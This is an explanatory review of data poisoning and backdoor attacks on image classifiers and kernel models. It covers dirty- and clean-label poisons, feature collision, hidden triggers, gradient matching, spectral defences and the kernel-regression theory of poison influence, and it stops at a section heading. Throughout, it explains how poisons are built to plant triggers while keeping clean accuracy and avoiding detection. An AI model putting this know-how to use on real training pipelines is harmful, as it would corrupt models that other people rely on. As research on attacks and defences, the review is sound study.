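# Data poisoning of kernel methods and neural networks: backdoor triggers, clean-label poisons and the limits of spectral defences

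## What data poisoning is and how attacks and defences are scored

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. A classifier, which sorts inputs into classes, starts as a large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, have no useful values yet. A training program changes the weights until the formula reproduces the labels on a large set of examples, such as "bird" for a photograph or "spam" for an email. Someone who can add or alter a few of those examples can change what the trained model does without modifying the model directly.

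Data poisoning is older than the current interest in neural networks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that wrote signatures for detecting computer worms, and the first on spam filters to 2008. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, also includes cases from outside the laboratory, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from the users it was supposed to learn from.

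Attackers have three aims. In indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls an availability attack, the attacker wants the model to fail on everything, so that nobody can use it. In the spam attack of 2008, the attackers filled spam messages with words from ordinary mail, and the filter then blocked ordinary mail too. Operators usually notice this kind of poisoning because accuracy on routine tests drops. Targeted poisoning aims at one chosen input, or a handful, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. A backdoor is a planted rule that makes the model misbehave only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger, so the model still passes its ordinary tests. The trigger can be a few changed pixels, a faint pattern over the whole image or, for face recognition, a real pair of sunglasses. Its strength is the size of the change it makes to the input. A backdoor attacker has to alter both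 the training set and, later, the input that should go wrong, and NIST notes that no other attack in the literature needs control of both.

### Wrong labels and right labels

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is with dirty-label poisons, which are training samples with wrong labels. For example, the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of an aeroplane and labels it "bird". Nothing in the picture except the trigger explains that label, so training links the trigger to the class. The weakness is that a person who compares the picture with its label can see that the label is wrong, however faint the trigger is.

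A clean-label poison carries a label that a human checker would accept. Attackers may choose it for stealth, or use it because they can't control the labels. In NIST's example of malware classification, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but anti-virus software assigns the label. Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out because the image's own content already predicts its label, so the model learns the trigger less readily. They typically need more poisoned samples, according to NIST, and *NT-ML* (2025), which presents a backdoor defence, describes them as stealthier but less successful. However, the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) cites clean-label attacks that reached high success with very few poisons.

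### Who controls what

Whether a defence can work depends on what the attacker and defender can each access. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possible cases by what the user obtains from a third party.

| The user takes from outside | The attacker controls | The defender controls |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset | The training examples | The data, the training run, the model and its deployment |
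| A training service | The examples and the training run, but not the model's architecture | The finished model and its deployment |
| A finished model | The examples, the training run and the model | The deployment, and the model itself if its files come with it |

Data poisoning in the strict sense belongs to the first row. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), who introduced the spectral signatures defence in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume an attacker who knows the network's architecture and training algorithm and can corrupt the data, while the user does the training. Researchers deliberately assume this much knowledge because a defence that survives a well-informed attacker should also survive one who knows less.

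Cinà and colleagues list four things a defender may have: the poisoned training data, a separate set of clean examples, control of the training run, and access to the model's weights. Detectors differ in which of these they need. In *PSBD* (2024), the defender has the suspect dataset, full control over training and a small, unlabelled clean set, but does not know whether there is any poison, how much, or in which class. The defender in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) has no clean validation data.

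*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) studies two defenders. One has the model and the poisoned data, and the other has the model and only a small set of clean data. The second defender cannot use a method that picks poisoned samples out of the training set. Even the clean set may contain poisons if people vetted it by checking labels, because clean-label poisons could pass that check.

### Scoring an attack

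Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger, and the attacker wants poisoning to leave it unchanged. In a typical experiment by Tran and colleagues, poisoned networks kept 92–93% clean accuracy, the same as an unpoisoned network, and misclassified close to 90% of triggered images.

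*Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) computes the attack success rate (ASR) only on inputs from classes other than the target, because classifying a bird as a bird is correct even when bird is the target class. ASR should also be compared with the rate for a model trained on clean data, which is rarely zero. For one trigger that Tran and colleagues tried, a network trained on clean data already put 8.0% of the triggered images in the target class, so their defence, which left 8.3%, removed almost all of the backdoor's effect.

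The third number, the poison fraction, is the share of samples that are poisoned, but researchers divide by different totals. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes of 5,000. If an attacker adds 500 aeroplanes with a trigger and the label "bird", those 500 images are 1% of the 50,000 training images but about 9% of the 5,500 images now labelled "bird". Tran and colleagues ran attacks of this size and call them 10%, because they divide by the 5,000 clean birds. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, use the share of the source class that the attacker converts, which is twice the share of the whole training set when there are two classes of equal size.

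These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The share of the whole set measures how much of the data supply the attacker must reach. The share of one class matters for defences that examine each class separately, such as spectral signatures. The gap between the two shares grows with the number of classes. If the same 50,000 images were split into a hundred classes of 500, those 500 poisons would still be 1% of the training set but half of the class they joined. Two papers that both report "1%" can therefore describe attacks that differ by a factor of ten or more.

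### Scoring a detector

A detector that searches the training set for poisoned samples has two scores. The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean samples it flags.

In one run, Tran and colleagues added 250 poisons to a class of 5,000 images. Their defence ranks the images in each class by an outlier score and discards the highest-scoring ones, one and a half times as many as the assumed number of poisons. Here it discarded 375 images from the poisoned class. These included 193 of the 250 poisons, a true-positive rate of 77%, and 182 clean images, a false-positive rate of 3.6%. A defender who does not know which class the attacker chose must prune all ten classes, which removes roughly 3,560 clean images along with the 193 poisons, so about 95% of the discarded images are harmless. This problem is common when searching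 for something rare, and at fixed true- and false-positive rates it gets worse as the poison fraction falls.

Retraining on the remaining images still cut ASR from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network that never saw poison, without reducing clean accuracy. The 57 missed poisons were evidently too few to plant the backdoor again. A detector can therefore miss a quarter of the poisons and still stop the attack, while one with a higher true-positive rate could fail against an attack that needs only ten poisoned samples. This is why it is useful to report both the detection rates and the ASR after retraining. For defences that judge whole models instead of single samples, the same two detection rates are calculated over models.

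### Kernels, networks and representations

Much of the exact theory concerns a model simpler than a neural network. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The number ℓ, the length scale, sets what counts as far: at a distance of ℓ the similarity is 0.61, and at three times ℓ it is 0.01.

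Kernel ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the n training points x₁, …, xₙ:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with α = (K + nλI)⁻¹ y.

Here y is the list of training labels (say +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with the sign of f(x) as the predicted class), K is the n-by-n table of similarities between training points, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. With a single training point, the exponential kernel and λ = 0.1, the formula gives α = y/1.1, so the model reproduces about 91% of the label at that point. With many points, the matrix inverse accounts for the similarity between them, so near-duplicates share their influence. Theorists like this model because it is an explicit function of the training data. Adding a poisoned point adds a row and a column to K and an entry to y, and the change in any prediction can be worked out by algebra.

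The neural tangent kernel (NTK) connects this to neural networks. For a given input, the gradient of a network's output with respect to its weights lists how much the output would change if each weight moved slightly. The NTK of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients. It is large when the same small adjustment of the weights would strongly change the output on both inputs. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018, as Hayase and Oh recount, that this kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. An infinitely wide network trained on squared error makes the same predictions as kernel regression with the NTK. In real networks, which have finite width, the kernel changes during training.

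Neural networks can train in two regimes. In the lazy regime, the network's internal features stay fixed and training only changes how the model combines them, as in a kernel method. In the feature-learning regime, the features adapt to the data. Seddik and Seddik stress that modern networks operate in this second regime. Theorems about kernels apply directly to lazy networks, but only by analogy to feature-learning ones. The distinction matters for backdoors because a network that learns features can learn one for the trigger.

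Detectors mostly examine a network's learned representations, which are the vectors of activations that a late layer of the trained network gives for its inputs. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar vectors. The covariance matrix of a set of these vectors records how their coordinates vary together and determines the variance along any direction. Its top eigenvector is the direction of largest variance. If a small group of poisoned samples sits well away from the clean samples of its class, the separation adds variance along the line between the two groups, and the top eigenvector may turn towards that line. The trace that the poisoned samples leave in the covariance matrix is called a spectral signature.

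### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorem holds for any model that meets its assumptions, but how closely a real network matches that model has to be measured. Hayase and Oh measured this on a two-class task, trucks and deer. Ten poisons gave an ASR of 95.2% in the kernel model and 72.1% in the actual network, while a single poison gave 85.2% and 11.0%. In a controlled experiment, researchers plant the poisons themselves, so they know which samples are poisoned. They can establish that an attack or a defence works on that network, dataset and trigger, but they get little evidence about triggers they did not try. In comparative tests, researchers run several defences against the same attacks, which lets them rank the defences on those attacks. An attacker who has read the ranking can try something else, and Li and colleagues warn that such adaptive attacks can probably get past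 defences that rest on observation alone. They add that defences with proofs generally do worse in practice, because real data seldom satisfy the assumptions. Field observations, such as the Tay case, show that people do feed bad data to working systems. However, they seldom come with a known poison fraction or an unpoisoned copy of the model for comparison, and they leave out backdoors that nobody noticed.

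## Experiments on image classifiers: wrongly labelled triggers and correctly labelled poisons

### Dirty-label poisons: BadNets and blended triggers

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks. In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a model, then checks the model's accuracy on a private set of clean examples. The trainer is the attacker and can change the training settings as well as the data.

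Gu and colleagues first experimented on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where ordinary images are always dark. They copied some training images, added the pixel and gave the copies the attacker's label. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Every network had an ASR above 99.9%, and its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an unpoisoned network, which classified 99.5% of them correctly. Raising the poison fraction made the backdoor more reliable but the classifier less accurate. The attack still worked when triggered copies made up 10% of the training set.

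The second experiment used 8,612 photographs containing American traffic signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Three networks, each trained with a different sticker, classified between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average clean accuracy was 90.0% without poison and between 87.1% and 90.2% with it. However, one poisoned network recognised only 76% of clean speed-limit signs, against 88% for the unpoisoned one, which a customer might have noticed by checking each class separately instead of the average. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

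These experiments give little evidence of how much poison an attacker needs without control of training. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with a standard network and training procedure, and found that about 75 poisons, or 0.15% of the whole training set, were enough. The basic design has lasted. *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a defence, calls BadNets the most common backdoor attack.

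Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor the training data and can only add a few images to the training set. The task was to recognise 1,283 people in about 600,000 frames from YouTube videos. Their blended trigger is a picture laid over the whole photograph, and its opacity sets the trigger's strength. An attacker can keep the opacity low in the training images, which somebody may inspect, and raise it at test time.

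With 115 poisons that carried a cartoon at 2% opacity, ASR was 37% when the test images carried the cartoon at 10% opacity and 83% at 20%. With 577 poisons, the two rates rose to 93% and 99.9%. Clean accuracy stayed above 97%, compared with 97.8% for an unpoisoned network. Chen and colleagues also tried a trigger that a person could wear, pasting sunglasses onto 57 photographs, which gave an ASR above 90%.

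The 115 poisons are about 0.02% of the whole training set, but this percentage understates how heavily the attack poisoned the target person's images. All the poisons carried that person's name, and the average person in the data has fewer than 500 images, so roughly a fifth of the images under that name were poisons. Chen and colleagues also showed the network the same number of images per person in each pass over the data, so the target person's images counted as much as anyone else's, regardless of their share of the training set.

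### Why a correct label usually defeats the trigger

All of these poisons have wrong labels, and Turner and colleagues showed that some of them are easy to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and ran it on a CIFAR-10 training set in which 100 of the 50,000 images were dirty-label poisons. The 300 images with the highest loss, which measures how badly a prediction fits the label, contained about 20 of the poisons, whereas a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

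Turner and colleagues tried to avoid wrong labels by putting the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, but the attack failed. Even with the trigger on 25% of the target class (2.5% of the whole training set), the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

The reason is that with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an image pushes up the network's score for the correct class with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently gives that class. A bird image with p = 0.99 pushes with a strength of 0.01, while one with p = 0.3 pushes with a strength of 0.7, seventy times as hard. Training then strengthens whatever feature can raise the score, and if the image's own content is a poor guide to its label, the trigger is the easiest feature to use.

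Turner and colleagues therefore kept the labels correct and made the content harder to classify. They either used a generative network to move an image part of the way towards another class or added an adversarial perturbation, a small change computed to mislead a separate classifier. They limited the changes so that every image they inspected still matched its label. The adversarial perturbations worked better. With 75 poisons, or 1.5% of the target class, ASR exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Clean accuracy did not change noticeably, except when every image in the target class carried the trigger and the network relied on it completely, failing on clean images of that class.

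These first results came from a fully visible trigger. With fainter triggers, the attack failed at 75 poisons but worked at 300 (6% of the class and 0.6% of the whole set) or more. As in the face experiments, using a stronger trigger at test time helped the attacker a lot. Wherever the faint trigger gave an ASR above 20%, switching to the fully visible one at test time raised it to nearly 100%.

Two further measurements by Turner and colleagues support the explanation. They tracked the loss on the poisoned images during training and found that it was as low as on clean images, or lower, when the trigger was present. It stayed high to the end when the trigger was removed, so the network had not learned to recognise those images by their content. They also tried random noise in place of the computed changes. A little noise made the attack stronger, but a lot ruined it. They attribute the failure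 to a weak link between trigger and class, which is enough to classify an image with no content left in it but too weak to overrule the content of a clear photograph at test time. The best poisons for the attacker therefore contain evidence for the wrong class, which the trigger has to outweigh during training.

*HaS-Nets* (2020) tested its defence against the version of the attack based on a generative network. With 25% of the target class poisoned, ASR without the defence was 93% on CIFAR-10 but only 61% on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. That is a large share of the class to poison, and a dirty-label attacker needs far less.

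### Feature collision

A different kind of clean-label poison needs no trigger. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that aims to make a network misclassify one chosen test image without altering that image. Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a fish to be classified as "dog". The attacker slightly changes a photograph of a dog so that it still looks like the same dog but has almost the same learned representation as the fish. A person correctly labels the changed photograph "dog", and it goes into the training set.

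The attack works because the last layer of a network sees only the representation. In a two-class task, the layer computes a score w·f(x), where f(x) is the representation of image x and w is a list of weights. For a poison p and a target t,

|w·f(p) − w·f(t)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖f(p) − f(t)‖.

If the two representations are nearly identical, their scores must also be close, unless the weights are very large. Training pushes the poison's score towards "dog", so the fish's score moves towards "dog" too.

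Shafahi and colleagues tested this on transfer learning, in which a user retrains part of a network for a new task. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, froze all but the last layer, and trained that layer on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish. A single poison caused the misclassification in all 1,099 trials, each of which had a different target. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

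This perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every label exactly, including the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker can't generally expect 100% success. The attack also requires knowledge of the frozen network, because two images that collide in one network may be far apart in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, a 2019 follow-up, calls feature collision reliable when the attacker knows the victim's model. It presents an attack that surrounds the target with several poisons to make success more likely on unfamiliar networks.

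A single poison failed when all the layers could change. In this test, on CIFAR-10, the target was an aeroplane and the poison was a slightly altered frog. The inequality still held, but training had changed f. The network adjusted its early layers until the poison's representation moved back among the frogs and away from the target. This is ordinary learning, because the poison is a picture of a frog and better features represent it as one. The boundary between the classes rotated by 23 degrees on average to take in the poison in the frozen network, but hardly moved in the fully trainable one.

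To stop the network from separating the poisons from the target, Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 poisons (0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set), made from different images with a faint copy of the target blended into each. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the aim was to have a bird classified as a dog. When the aim was to have an aeroplane classified as a frog, it succeeded 53% of the time with randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% with those that were hardest for the network to classify.

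Shafahi and colleagues used a small network in these trials because measuring a success rate meant retraining it hundreds of times. The network was only 74.5% accurate on clean images, and it started from weights already trained on clean data before training for only ten passes over the poisoned set. Their result is therefore evidence about briefly updating an existing model. A model trained from random weights has much longer to learn features that separate the poisons from the target.

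### Hidden triggers

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) combined feature collision with a backdoor. The poisons look like normal images of the target class, but their representations match those of images from another class, the source class, with a small patch pasted on. The patch is the trigger, and it never appears in the training set. Training moves the decision boundary so that the poisons fall on the target side, and source images with the patch tend to fall there too.

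Saha and colleagues tested this on ten random pairs of ImageNet categories with a frozen network, retraining only the last layer. They added 100 poisons to 800 clean images of the target class, so poisons made up 11% of that class and about 6% of the whole set. Clean accuracy was 98.2%. Accuracy on source images with the patch fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, an ASR of about 56% in this two-class task, though it varied widely between pairs. A dirty-label attack with the patch visible in the training images reached about 58%, so hiding the trigger barely reduced the attack's success under these conditions.

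The conditions favoured the attacker, however, because the early layers of each network stayed frozen and the attack was never tested on a full training run. When Saha and colleagues built the poisons on an earlier layer, ASR was about 50% if they retrained only the last layer and about 35% if they retrained the final three. In a harder test, they retrained the last layer of a classifier with all 1,000 ImageNet categories, and ASR was 36% with 400 poisons and 63% with 1,000. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, call the attack ineffective against networks trained from scratch, meaning from random starting weights.

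### Gradient matching

Feature collision depends on a poison's position in the feature space of one particular network, and training can change that position. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) instead designed poisons around the changes they cause in the weights. Like Shafahi and colleagues, they wanted a network to misclassify one unaltered test image.

Training moves the weights θ by small steps against the gradient g of the training loss, so that θ becomes θ − ηg, where η is the step size. Let A(θ) be the loss on the target image when it carries the attacker's wrong label. The attacker wants A to be small, but the target is not in the training set. For a small step,

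A(θ − ηg) ≈ A(θ) − η g·∇A(θ).

If g and ∇A point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive and the step lowers A, even though the training program never sees the target. Geiping and colleagues therefore altered correctly labelled images, within a limit on the change to each pixel, so that the images' combined gradient lined up with ∇A. An altered image of a dog still looks normal to a person, but training the network to call it a dog also makes the network more likely to call the target a dog. The neural tangent kernel is built from closely related inner products between gradients, which connects this attack to the theory of poisoned kernel models.

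They also proved that if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough, training approaches a stationary point of A, where its gradient vanishes. Alignment is the weakest assumption, because the attacker computes the poisons on one trained network with fixed weights, while the victim's network starts from different weights and passes through many others. No theorem guarantees that the alignment will carry over, so Geiping and colleagues measured it. The average alignment stayed positive throughout training in a network trained on poisoned data, but was negative in one trained on clean data, so normal training worked against the attacker.

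With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, the gradient-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues succeeded in 90% of trials against ResNet-18, an 18-layer network trained from scratch. When they replaced gradient matching with feature collision and kept the rest of the procedure, success fell to about 1%. On a six-layer network, where both attacks were allowed to change the images more, feature collision succeeded in 52.5% of trials and gradient matching in 86%. Feature collision depends heavily on network depth, so its earlier successes on small networks were a poor guide to larger ones. Each rate comes from ten pairs of target and poison set, with eight freshly trained networks per pair, and the standard errors range from about 1 to 13 percentage points.

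The attack's success also depends on how the victim trains the network. Most practitioners use data augmentation, randomly cropping and flipping images during training. In one test the attack succeeded every time against networks trained without augmentation, but only 32.5% of the time against networks trained with it. Geiping and colleagues recovered most of the lost success rate by accounting for augmentation when they made the poisons.

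The attack also worked on ImageNet, where earlier methods needed an impractical amount of computation to poison a network trained from scratch. With 0.05% of the training set altered, a newly trained ResNet-18 misclassified the target 80% of the time. All the poisons come from the class that the attacker wants the target to join. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so an average class is 0.1% of the training set, and the attacker altered about half of one class. On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 1% of the training set, which is 10% of one class. The ImageNet attack therefore altered a share of the training set twenty times smaller than the CIFAR-10 attack did, but a share of the poisoned class five times larger.

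They also uploaded one poisoned ImageNet set to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model without revealing its design. In five runs, the model ranked the attacker's label first for the target once and in its top five every time. This shows that the poison can affect an unfamiliar system, but one target is too few to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

Souri and colleagues later used gradient matching to build a hidden-trigger backdoor attack on networks trained from scratch. They also carefully selected which images to poison and repeatedly retrained the attacker's own model. They describe the attack as the first hidden-trigger attack to work on networks trained from scratch, and demonstrate it on ImageNet.

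### The same conditions for every attack

Each of these papers chose its own network, training procedure, dataset and budget, so their success rates are hard to compare. In 2020 Schwarzschild and colleagues published a benchmark, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, that fixes these choices. In its test of training from scratch, the attacker may alter 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set and change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Every attack is tested on the same 100 scenarios. The attacker makes the poisons with ResNet-18, and the benchmark measures success on that network and two others. Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching under these conditions and compared the results with the benchmark's figures for four earlier attacks.

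| Attack | Source | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Shafahi and colleagues | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Several poisons around the target | *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | Turner and colleagues | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Hidden trigger | Saha and colleagues | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Gradient matching, poisons made on one network | Geiping and colleagues | 45% | 36% | 8% |
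| Gradient matching, poisons made on all three types of network | Geiping and colleagues | 49% | 38% | 35% |

The four earlier attacks had succeeded in between about half and all of their trials in the main experiments of their original papers, but here none succeeded in more than 4%. Feature collision and hidden triggers fairly clearly did poorly because they rely on a representation that stays nearly fixed, which training from scratch doesn't provide. Both can still work against a user who downloads a pre-trained network and retrains its last layer, a common way to build a classifier.

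The label-consistent backdoor's low score is more surprising, because Turner and colleagues trained their networks from scratch and succeeded with fewer poisons than the benchmark allows. The benchmark's limit of 8 on changes to pixel values may explain part of the difference. Even the faintest trigger Turner and colleagues used changed pixel values by 16, so the limit would rule that trigger out if it applied to triggers. The benchmark also used a 2018 version of the attack. The low score shows that the attack depends on its original conditions, and an attacker who can choose those conditions may still succeed.

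Gradient matching did far better, but its success rate also fell. It was 45% on ResNet-18, half of what Geiping and colleagues measured with the same poison fraction and pixel changes of up to 16. The poisons transferred well to MobileNet-V2, which has a similar design, but poorly to VGG11 until the attacker included that type of network when making them. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can therefore make poisons using several types of network, but this helps only against the types they include.

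CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and many of the trials with larger photographs retrained just the last layers of an existing network. Most experiments tested one architecture at a time. Researchers keep the tests small partly because each estimate of a success rate requires training many networks. The experiments show that clean-label poisons can work, but they give weak grounds for predicting how many poisons an attack would need against a much larger model or in a longer training run.

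Researchers have proposed more clean-label attacks since the benchmark appeared. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* lists Narcissus, designed for an attacker with limited information, and FFCBA, a family of clean-label backdoors that can target every class. Success rates from the papers that introduce such attacks deserve the same caution as the 2018 and 2019 figures, which fell from more than half to almost nothing when other researchers set the test conditions. The model that Seddik and Seddik solve exactly assumes that the attacker changes the labels, so its predictions about poison fraction and trigger strength do not directly cover clean-label attacks.

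## Kernel regression: how a few poisoned points move a prediction

Kernel models let researchers calculate the effect of a poison instead of estimating it from hundreds of training runs. The first kernel classifier that researchers poisoned was the support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest margin it can find. Like kernel regression, it predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to training points. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) tested an indiscriminate attack, which aims to raise the error on ordinary data. They trained SVMs on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, added one image with the wrong label, and gradually altered that image to increase the error. In the runs they display, this single poison, about 1% of the training set, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than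 the wrong label did alone. The attacker in these tests knew all the training data and chose the poison's label, and Biggio and colleagues call control of the label an important practical limitation.

They also tried two kernels on an artificial two-dimensional problem. With the linear kernel, which is the inner product of two inputs, the damage kept growing as the poison moved away from the data, so they had to cap the distance. With the exponential kernel, the damage peaked when the poison was close to the data. How a kernel treats distant points also matters for backdoors.

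### The effect of one added point

Biggio and colleagues could predict only the effects of small movements of a poison point, because the form of an SVM's solution changes whenever a point enters or leaves the margin. The solution to kernel ridge regression always has the same form, and the effect of one poison point has an exact formula.

Take a model trained on n clean points, with predictions f(x), and add a poison p with label y_p. Write c for nλ, the penalty term in the training equations, and k(x) for the list of similarities between x and the n clean points. If c stays the same when the poison joins, the new weights satisfy

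(K + cI)α + k(p)β = y

k(p)ᵀα + (k(p, p) + c)β = y_p

where α holds the weights of the clean points and β is the weight of the poison. According to the first equation, the clean points' weights change by −(K + cI)⁻¹k(p)β, which cancels much of the poison's effect on the clean data. Substituting this into the second equation gives the poison's weight:

β = (y_p − f(p)) / (u(p, p) + c), with u(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − k(x)ᵀ(K + cI)⁻¹k(x′).

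At a test input a, the poison contributes βk(a, p) directly, and the change in the clean points' weights cancels part of it. What remains is

shift at a = (y_p − f(p)) · u(a, p) / (u(p, p) + c).

Hayase and Oh derive this formula for c = 0. The version with c is also standard in Bayesian optimization. *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) uses it to work out, before the next experiment is run, how its result would change a model's predictions.

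The factor y_p − f(p) is the label surprise, the gap between the poison's label and the clean model's prediction for it. The function u measures overlap, the similarity between two inputs after subtracting what the clean data already account for. A kernel represents each input as a vector of features, and the clean data span some of the directions in that feature space. When c = 0, u compares only the parts of two vectors that lie outside this span. A poison therefore moves the prediction at a triggered input if its label differs from the clean model's prediction and the overlap between the two inputs is nonzero.

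Kernel ridge regression gives the same predictions as a Gaussian process, a model that treats the unknown function as random and updates its probability distribution with each observation. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) reviews this equivalence. In the Gaussian process, u(p, p) is the variance that remains at p after fitting the clean data, and u(a, p) is the remaining covariance between a and p. The poison acts like a false measurement. It has the most influence over inputs whose values are still uncertain given the clean data and, under the model, vary together with the value at the poison.

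This explains why backdoors barely affect clean accuracy. With c = 0, u(x, p) is zero whenever x is a clean training point, so adding a poison doesn't change the predictions there. Predictions on other clean inputs change little if the training data cover their surroundings well. It also explains why triggers fail on correctly labelled images. The label surprise plays the role that 1 − p plays under cross-entropy. If "bird" is +1 and "aeroplane" is −1, an aeroplane labelled "bird" has a surprise of about 2. A correctly labelled bird has a surprise close to 0, so the shift is also close to 0, however large the overlap. The harder images that Turner and colleagues used increase the surprise while keeping the label correct.

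### Why a poison close to clean data is strong

A poison very close to a clean point can shift a prediction a lot, even if it does not closely resemble the triggered inputs it is meant to affect. The formula divides by the poison's overlap with itself, u(p, p). The clean data leave almost nothing about such a poison unexplained, so u(p, p) is small and dividing by it makes the shift large.

In a toy example, one clean training point has label −1, and the trigger moves an input away from it by one length scale of the exponential kernel. The poison has label +1 and lies either between the clean point and the triggered input or at the triggered input.

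| Distance of the poison from the clean point | Score of the triggered input, c = 0 | Score of the triggered input, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | −0.61 | −0.55 |
| 1 (on top of the triggered input) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 12.1 | 0.58 |

Without a penalty, the model must equal −1 at the clean point and +1 at the poison. If the two points are a tenth of a length scale apart, the function has to climb steeply between them, and because it is smooth, it keeps climbing past the poison and overshoots at the triggered input. If the clean point were also labelled +1, the function would be almost flat there and the poison would have almost no effect.

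The penalty limits this effect, since the denominator u(p, p) + c can't fall below c. In the last column, the closest poison has less effect than one at a moderate distance, because fitting both labels closely would require large weights, and the penalty makes it better to miss both slightly. Robust kernel regression also limits a poison's effect, by giving less weight to points with large residuals.

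Hayase and Oh give a general version of the argument for small changes to clean images. If the model fits the clean labels exactly and the poison is a clean image of the other class plus a small perturbation, then to first order, halving the perturbation halves u(a, p) but quarters u(p, p), so the ratio u(a, p)/u(p, p) doubles. With a larger ratio, a poison can shift predictions even for triggered images that overlap poorly with it, which matters because a trigger has to work on many different images. If the attacker has more poisons, each triggered image is more likely to match one of them well, so the individual poisons can be further from the clean data.

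The poisons that Hayase and Oh's computer search produced fit this account, at least for a faint striped trigger that covers the whole image. The search weakened the stripes in the training images, and weakened them more when it was allowed fewer poisons. When the trigger was a small checkered patch, the search faded the patch in some images and left it unchanged in others. They suspect that the search got stuck before it reached the best solution.

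A poison can also exploit a direction in which the clean data have almost no component. For a linear kernel, suppose the poison is perpendicular to every clean training point. Then k(p) is all zeros, f(p) = 0, and the shift is y_p(a·p) / (‖p‖² + c). The prediction for a clean input perpendicular to p doesn't change. If the attacker adds p to that input, the prediction shifts by y_p‖p‖² / (‖p‖² + c), which is close to y_p when ‖p‖² is much larger than c. The shift can be this large because no clean training point constrains the model along p.

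In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved theorems based on this idea for linear classifiers, linear regression and ReLU networks. Earlier proofs that one poison is enough assumed that the attacker knows the exact training data or its distribution. In their theorem for linear classifiers, the attacker needs only coarse facts, such as the number of training points, a limit on their size and the training settings. The proof uses the fact that a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to most data. If the direction is exactly perpendicular to all clean data, the poisoned and clean linear models give identical predictions on clean inputs.

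The theorem requires a poison whose length grows roughly in proportion to the size of the training set, unless its overlap with the clean data is zero. A poison that long would stand out among normal inputs, and Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection out of their analysis, so the theorem shows that one poison can be enough but not that it would pass a check for outliers. On seven standard datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report 100% ASR with poisons far shorter than the worst case.

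### Many copies of the same poison

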